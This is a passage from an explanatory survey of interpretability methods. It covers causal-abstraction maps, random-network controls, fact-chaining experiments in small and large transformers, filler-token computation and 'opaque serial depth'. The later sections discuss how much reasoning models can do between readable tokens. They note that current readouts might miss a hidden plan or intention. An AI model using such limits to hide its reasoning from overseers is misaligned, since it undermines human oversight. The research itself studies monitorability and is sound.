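Another task gave a small network two pairs of random vectors. The correct output was "true" if both pairs matched or neither did, and "false" if only one did. Because the vectors were random, practically every test input was new. The most flexible map still reached more than 80% agreement with an untrained network, presumably because comparing vectors is easy enough for the map to learn by itself. But one proposed algorithm for this task stayed near 50% with every map Sutter and colleagues tried, so maps of practical size can't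 match every algorithm. The researchers think a larger map would have succeeded.

Researchers usually respond by allowing only linear maps. This assumes that the network stores its variables linearly, but the small recurrent networks that stored tokens at different scales did not. Linear maps also sometimes agreed with the algorithm more often than the model solved the task, so they too may have learned part of the task. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how complex a map should be allowed to be.

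Copying a whole vector from one run to another avoids the problem because there is no map to train. The experiments on chained sums and on trees mostly used this method.

### Random networks as a control

The title of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* comes from a 2009 study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. A standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. The researchers had tested many places in the brain without correcting for the number of tests.

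The same can happen with a neural network if a researcher probes every layer and position and reports only the best scores. Correcting for the number of tests solves that problem. It doesn't help if a probe really can read the value but would read it from a random network as well. The proposed remedy is to repeat the whole analysis on $B$ networks with random weights and calculate

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random networks that score at least as well}}{B + 1}.$$

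If the trained network beats all of 20 random ones, $p$ is 1/21, or about 0.048.

Running this test with 100 random networks changed several conclusions about language models. Probes on every layer of BERT told positive film reviews from negative ones far better than chance, but no layer did significantly better than the random networks. For identifying parts of speech, only the middle layers did significantly better than the random networks. As with ELMo, much of the part-of-speech information was already in the word vectors.

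Which parts of the model to randomize depends on the question. To test a probe that predicted the locations of places from their names, researchers kept the trained word vectors of Pythia-160M and randomized only the layers above them. The probe explained about 45% of the variation before the first layer and about 38% after the last random layer. The fully trained model did significantly better than the partly randomized one only in its final layers. To test whether layer 1 computes the 7 in the chained sum, a researcher should likewise keep the trained token vectors and randomize layer 1.

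Comparing a trained network with a random one can't reveal every mistake, because a wrong account may still fit the trained network much better than the random one.

### Testing the methods on known algorithms

To measure how often a method accepts a wrong account, researchers need networks whose algorithm they already know. The compiler Tracr produces such networks by turning programs written in RASP into transformer weights. InterpBench is a collection of transformers trained so that chosen parts of each network must carry out a chosen algorithm. In both cases, a researcher can check whether a method finds the parts that carry out the algorithm and leaves out the rest.

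Sutter and colleagues ran a test of this kind on small networks without attention. Each input consisted of three pairs of vectors. Let p, q and r mean that the first, second and third pairs match, respectively. The network had to answer yes if q was true and at least one of the others was. One algorithm computes "p and q" and "q and r", then checks whether either is true. Another computes "p or r" and q, then checks whether both are true.

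Swaps can distinguish these algorithms even though ordinary inputs can't. When all three pairs match, a swap that makes "p and q" false leaves the first algorithm's answer at yes, because "q and r" is still true. A swap that makes q false in the second algorithm changes its answer to no.

Sutter and colleagues trained networks to hold one algorithm's variables in chosen neurons of the second layer, then tested both algorithms on each network. Half the swaps were meant to change the answer, so swaps that had no effect would score 50%.

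| Algorithm the network was trained to use | Map | Agreement with that algorithm | Agreement with the other one |
|---|---|---|---|
| (p and q) or (q and r) | Linear | About 100% | About 75% |
| (p and q) or (q and r) | Non-linear | About 100% | Almost as high |
| q and (p or r) | Linear | About 100% | About 65% |
| q and (p or r) | Non-linear | 100% | 100% |

With non-linear maps, the wrong algorithm passed practically every time. With linear maps, the right one scored higher, but the wrong one still scored well above 50%. The two algorithms share information, since "p and q" can be true only if q is. A score of 75% for a single hypothesis could therefore look like partial support for an algorithm that the network doesn't use. Testing a rival algorithm on the same network makes such a score easier to interpret.

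These results may be too favourable to linear maps. Training had placed each variable in neurons that the researchers chose, so the variables were stored in a form that a linear map can find. Similarly, the compiler gives each variable in a compiled network its own part of the residual stream. An ordinary network may spread a variable over many directions, keep backup copies or combine several methods, as the tree-search network did. A method that fails on a known algorithm is unlikely to be reliable elsewhere, but even one that succeeds could have a much higher error rate on an ordinary network.

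Researchers could narrow this gap by training two networks with the same design and task as the one they want to explain. They would train one to work step by step and the other to work in parallel, without dictating where either stores its results, and check whether their tests distinguish the two. Parity would be a good first task because a network can compute it either by counting the ones or by combining bits in a tree.

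## What small models show about large language models

To answer "Who employs Ada's mother?", a model has to identify Ada's mother, Ruth, and then Ruth's employer, Acme. Researchers call the intermediate result, here Ruth, the bridge entity. They have studied such questions both in small transformers trained on invented facts and in language models with hundreds of billions of parameters. The task is therefore a good test of which findings from small networks also hold in large ones.

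### How a small network combines two facts

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, trained an 8-layer transformer on 40,000 invented facts about 2,000 entities, each with 20 relations to other entities. The training data stated every fact on its own and also included about 270,000 combined facts. For each combined fact, the input was an entity and two relations, such as `Ada mother employer`, and the network had to predict Acme, the employer of Ada's mother. The researchers left 2,000 of the single facts out of these combinations.

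After about 14,000 training steps, the network got over 99% of the training data right but at most 9.2% of new combinations. It needed roughly 50 times as many steps to get nearly all of the new combinations right, a delayed improvement that researchers call grokking. On combinations of the 2,000 reserved facts, accuracy stayed at zero even after 2 million steps.

Wang and colleagues used activation patching and the logit lens to see how the network worked. The logit lens applies the network's final output matrix to an earlier activation, which gives the token the network would predict if the remaining layers did nothing. Unlike a probe, the lens needs no training, so it can't learn to do the computation itself. But it misses values that the network stores in a different form from its outputs.

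In the fully trained network, the lower layers looked up Ada's mother and encoded Ruth at the position of `mother` by layer 5. The upper layers then combined Ruth with `employer` at the last position to look up her employer, Acme.

The lens could read Ruth at that position long before the network combined facts reliably. This is expected, because causal masking makes the activations at `mother` the same whether or not `employer` follows, and the network has learned to answer `Ada mother` with Ruth. Reading the bridge entity there shows only that the network can retrieve Ada's mother. The patching results are better evidence, because replacing the vector at `mother` hardly affected the answer at first but affected it more as the network learned to handle new combinations. However, Wang and colleagues counted any change in the answer. The result would be more convincing if replacing Ruth with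 Mary had produced Mary's employer.

They attribute the delay to how much the network has to store. Memorizing everything means storing over 310,000 facts, while doing two lookups in a row requires at most two copies of the 40,000 single facts. Training included weight decay, which penalizes large weights and so favours the method that stores less. Stronger weight decay did speed up the change, as did a higher ratio of combined to single facts. With 18 combined facts for every single fact, the network got 96.7% of new combinations right before it had finished fitting its training data.

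### Facts the network has never combined

The network needs two copies of a fact because it does the first lookup in its lower layers and the second in its upper layers. To find Ruth's employer in the second lookup, it must have that fact in its upper layers, and training doesn't reward it for storing a copy there unless the fact sometimes comes second in a combination. With the reserved facts, the lower layers still found the bridge entity, but the upper layers couldn't use it to find the answer.

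Comparison questions, such as whether Ada is older than Ben, don't have this problem. Wang and colleagues trained the same kind of network on them and found that it looked up both ages in the lower layers, at separate positions, and compared them in the upper layers. The network needed only one copy of each age, and it could also compare entities whose ages it had seen only as single facts. Both tasks combine two facts, but one lookup depends on the result of the other only in the first task.

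If the missing copy is the cause, letting the network use the same layers for both lookups should help. Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues tested this in *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026) with a looped transformer that ran the same four layers one, two, four or eight times. They used the same numbers of entities, relations and facts as Wang and colleagues. With one run, the network never learned to combine the reserved facts. With two runs it learned to in about 7,000 passes through the training data, and with four runs in about 2,000. An ordinary 8-layer network failed, although it does as much computation as two runs through four layers.

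Changing the training data can also solve the problem. Venuto and Venuto (2026), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, trained an ordinary 8-layer transformer on facts about 200 entities. They stated every fact twice, once as usual and once with a placeholder token that moved its relation to third place, where the second relation stands in a combined question. The network learned to combine the reserved facts, even though they never appeared in combination during training. It failed when only the reserved facts appeared in the new format. Without any combined facts in the training data, it couldn't combine facts at all. Their evidence is the networks' accuracy, which fits Wang and colleagues' explanation but doesn't show where each network stored its facts.

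Sharing weights across layers doesn't guarantee that a network can use every fact at both steps. In *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) taught 2,000 new facts to weight-sharing networks that could already combine the reserved facts. The networks could immediately use a new fact as the first in a combination, but when it came second, they found the bridge entity and not the answer.

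During training, one of these networks had seen every reserved fact as the second fact in combinations with other facts. It learned to combine the reserved facts with each other, but the bridge entity didn't appear in the lens's output when it did so. The lens may have failed to detect it, but the network also couldn't combine new facts with old ones, which makes it more likely that the network used a different method.

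Kohli and colleagues also trained looped networks on longer chains, adding one lookup at a time. One network needed over 1.3 million training steps to learn chains of up to four lookups, but few additional steps to reach 19. This fits the distinction between discovering a method and executing it. A network trained with eight runs through its four layers learned chains of 16 lookups, one for every two layers it passed through. With more runs at test time, it could handle chains of up to 24. Too many runs lowered accuracy, which Kohli and colleagues call overthinking.

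### From invented symbols to English sentences

Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, moved the experiment closer to ordinary language. They trained GPT-2 from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, which included details such as each person's birthday, university, one friend and one enemy. The model correctly answered 97% of questions about single facts, but about 1% of questions that required combining facts, such as when someone's friend was born.

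They then added text that combined facts about some of the people. Some of this text was in English and some consisted of triples, a structured format that lists a subject, a relation and an object. The results below are for questions that combine two facts:

| Added text | People it covers | Other people |
|---|---|---|
| Single facts as triples | 1% | 1% |
| Combined facts in English, naming the friend | 2% | 2% |
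| Combined facts in English, not naming the friend | 54% | 1% |
| Combined facts as triples, not naming the friend | 71% | 1% |
| Combined facts in both formats, with and without the name | 76% | 1% |

Even the 76% accuracy may not reflect two lookups. Text that gives the birthday of someone's friend without naming the friend already contains the answer to the later question, so the model could recall it directly. Karmim and colleagues suggest that the model learned associations about particular people instead of a reusable method. Accuracy on questions that combined three facts stayed at 1% to 2%.

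They conclude that a model can combine facts about a person only if its pretraining data included combined facts about that person. *How Do Transformers Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (2025) reports a similar dependence in networks trained on symbols. Venuto and Venuto's network is a counterexample to the general claim, because it combined facts that were never combined in its training data. But their method relies on every question having the same short format, and it isn't clear what the equivalent would be in ordinary text.

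### The bridge entity in pretrained models

In 2024, Sohee Yang and colleagues found that language models identify the bridge entity in prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". The evidence that the models then used it for the second lookup was weaker. That year, Eden Biran and colleagues found that models identify the bridge entity in early layers and do the second lookup in later ones. When a model gave a wrong answer, Biran's team copied a vector from a later layer into an earlier one, which corrected up to 66% of the failures.

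The improvement from putting a vector back into an earlier layer is what one would expect if the model had the second fact in its early layers but found the bridge entity too late to use it there, much as in Wang and colleagues' small network. But the vector also goes through some of the layers twice, and the extra computation might help for other reasons.

In 2025, Sohee Yang and colleagues extended their work with questions chosen to exclude shortcuts, such as a direct association between the song and the name of the singer's mother. It is difficult to exclude every shortcut because researchers usually can't search all of a model's training data. Karmim and colleagues make this point about Biran and colleagues' tests, which screened out shortcuts only when choosing the questions.

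*Internal Chain-of-Thought* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied 15 other two-step tasks in four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. In one task, the model was given five examples and had to turn "fast" into "Slow", its opposite with a capital letter. In the logit lens readings, the intermediate answer was strongest in the middle layers, and the final answer overtook it a few layers later. This order is consistent with a two-step computation, but "slow" and "Slow" probably have similar vectors, so the lens might partly be picking up an unfinished version of the final answer.

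Yang, Li and colleagues also ran a second test that doesn't depend on the lens. They stopped the models from attending to the examples from a certain layer onwards. When the block began at an earlier layer, the models often gave the intermediate answer, and when it began at a later layer, the final one. The models had evidently learned one part of the task from the examples before the other. Because the test tracks when the models learned what to do, it is only indirect evidence of when they did it.

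### Sums with written steps

Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, gave nine language models chained sums such as `A=1+B,B=2+3,A=?`. The prompts included three examples solved with written steps, and the models got nearly every sum right. Kudo and colleagues trained linear probes to read A and B at every layer and position:

| Value | Best probe accuracy before writing | Best probe accuracy once writing began |
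|---|---|---|
| B, from one addition | 29% to 67% | 95% to 100% |
| A, from two additions | 18% to 26% | 93% to 100% |

For A, probing before writing gave exactly the same accuracy, 17.8%, in five of the nine models. A probe would presumably get that accuracy by always guessing the most common digit. The higher accuracies for B aren't good evidence of early computation either, since a linear probe can often add two numbers that a model stores separately.

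Patching gave similar evidence. In Qwen2.5-7B, replacing activations in the problem statement rarely changed the final answer, while replacing those in the written steps often did. Kudo and colleagues conclude that the models work out the values as they write and that their written steps reflect that computation.

The experiment doesn't show what these models can do without writing out steps. The examples in the prompt indicated that there would be room for written steps, so the models had little need to compute B early. Lin and colleagues' networks had to answer in one pass, and at least one computed values like B internally.

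### Do harder problems use more layers?

If a model works step by step within a single pass, longer problems should take more layers to solve. *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) tested this on short family stories that link two people through 2 to 10 relationships. For example, if Michael has a son, John, and John has a sister, Elizabeth, the model has to identify Elizabeth as Michael's daughter.

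In some of the larger pretrained models, including Llama-3.1-8B and the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4-Reasoning, the logit lens showed the correct answer several layers earlier for short stories than for long ones. Most smaller models showed no such difference, but they answered few of the questions correctly, which left little to compare. In 2025, Csordás, Manning and Potts and, separately, Hu, Zhou and Zhang found no sign that models use more depth on harder tasks. Curth and colleagues suggest that those studies missed the effect because they defined difficulty more loosely and averaged over many tokens.

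Curth and colleagues also patched single relationships in the stories. In longer stories, information about a relationship usually began to spread to other positions at an earlier layer, and it also reached the final position earlier. However, these stories mainly involved siblings, and an extra sibling usually leaves the answer unchanged, so a longer story didn't necessarily need more steps. When they used more varied relationships, information still began to spread earlier in longer stories, but it no longer reached the final position earlier.

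The pattern became clearer when Curth and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of GPT-2 and Pythia models. Correct answers to longer stories then appeared in later layers, but the models lost their general ability to model language and did worse on stories longer than those in training. When the researchers changed only the attention weights, and only slightly, the models kept their language ability and handled longer stories, but answers appeared at about the same depth for every length. A model with only one task can apparently spread it over layers that a general model needs for other things.

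### Hidden work over filler tokens

Some large models answer better if meaningless tokens, such as a row of dots, come between the question and the answer. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, studied this in DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, two open-weight models with 671 billion and 1 trillion parameters:

| Task | Model | Without filler | With filler |
|---|---|---|---|
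| Add a given number to a remembered one | DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 72% |
| Add two remembered numbers | DeepSeek V3 | 21% | 24% |
| Add two remembered numbers | Kimi K2 | 27% | 36% |
| Give the last letter of a remembered name | DeepSeek V3 | 61% | 70% |
| Solve chained equations | DeepSeek V3 | 31% | 61% |
| Solve chained equations | Kimi K2 | 18% | 36% |

The dots add positions but no layers, so they give the models more room for parallel computation without increasing serial depth. Brinkmann and colleagues' small network used spare positions in a similar way.

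Suppose the model is asked for the atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon, which is 74 + 6 = 80. The logit lens typically showed the first number at the early dots, the second at later dots, and the sum in the last layers just before the answer. When DeepSeek V3 answered wrongly, the lens usually still showed the two numbers but not the sum, which means the model had retrieved both facts but failed to add them.

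Brauer and colleagues tested whether the model uses the information it holds at the dots by replacing the dots' keys and values, which later positions read, with those from another question. On the task with one remembered number, this raised the other question's answer from 96th to 11th place among the possible tokens and made it the model's output 13% of the time. For sums of two remembered numbers, replacing them at only the 12 positions where the lens could read the first number had 93% of the effect of replacing them at all the dots. Replacing them at the other 41 positions had little effect.

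Brauer and colleagues then tried to find the intermediate values without knowing them in advance. They combined the lens readings from all the dots into one ranked list of tokens. When the model had answered correctly, the right values were among the top two candidates in 35% to 85% of cases, depending on the task and model. When another language model interpreted the top 50 tokens, the rate rose to between 82% and 94%.

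The interpreting model relied heavily on context. When DeepSeek V3 added two remembered numbers, the interpreting model found both numbers 82% of the time from the full list, but only 36% of the time after the researchers removed everything that wasn't a number, such as the names of elements. All the tasks also had intermediate values that a word or number can name, and none gave the models a reason to hide them. The list might not contain a word that names a plan or an intention.

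### What carries over to large models

The methods carry over fairly well to large language models. The lens and patching both worked in models with hundreds of billions of parameters, but researchers lose some of the controls they have with small ones. They can't retrain such a large model with ten random seeds or remove every training document that mentions two facts together.

Small networks also suggest mechanisms to look for in large models. If a large model uses the circuit found in Wang and colleagues' network, it should sometimes find the bridge entity and still fail, and this should happen more often with facts it has rarely combined. Researchers can test both predictions. Confirming them would support the mechanism, but a different mechanism might produce the same failures.

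A small network can prove that something is possible. Venuto and Venuto's result, for example, shows that an ordinary transformer can combine facts that appeared only separately in its training data. A failure proves much less, because the network might have succeeded with different training data.

Experiments on small networks can't measure how often large models work in steps. Wang and colleagues chose to train on about seven combined facts for each single fact. In web text, that ratio differs from fact to fact, so a large model may combine some pairs of facts in steps and recall others directly.

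Limits on the number of steps don't carry over from small models to large ones either. On star graphs, Xu and colleagues' small network reached three steps, while GPT-5.4 reached seven. And since networks of the same design can learn different methods when trained on the same data in a different order, finding a method in a small network doesn't show that a large model uses it. For example, Lin and colleagues' network mishandled subtracted variables, but that isn't evidence that a large model makes the same mistake.

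### Measuring unwritten reasoning directly

Researchers can instead measure what large models do without writing out their reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute's 40-minute figure for GPT-6 Astra is one such measurement, but it is the time a strong student would need to solve the problems, and it can't be converted into a number of internal steps. A problem may take a student a long time because it requires many steps, or because it requires a fact that the model knows and the student doesn't.

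Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, calculate how much serial computation a model's design allows. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of basic operations a model can carry out between points that people can read, such as the tokens it writes. Each basic operation takes at most two numbers, so adding four numbers has a depth of 2, because two additions can happen at the same time and a third then adds their results.

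The exact depth depends on the shallowest reasonably sized circuit that computes the same function. That circuit is usually too hard to find, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate upper bounds. At the longest inputs Google's Gemma 3 models accept, these bounds range from 4,490 operations for the 1-billion-parameter model to 11,662 for the 27-billion-parameter model. Doubling the input length adds only 20 operations for the largest model. Many of the operations are additions inside matrix multiplications, so a depth of 11,662 allows far fewer than 11,662 steps of reasoning.

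The measure is more useful for comparing designs. A mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its weights for each token, had a calculated depth of 4,096. The same software gave 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B, which has a similar number of active parameters. Much of this difference may come from the number of layers, which is 28 in the mixture-of-experts model and 48 in Gemma 3 12B.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also consider models that feed their activations back into themselves instead of writing tokens. If people can't read those activations, opaque serial depth grows in proportion to the number of times the model feeds them back. Running the same layers repeatedly, as Kohli and colleagues did, has the same effect. This change, which let their networks combine unfamiliar facts, would therefore also let a language model do more reasoning between written tokens.
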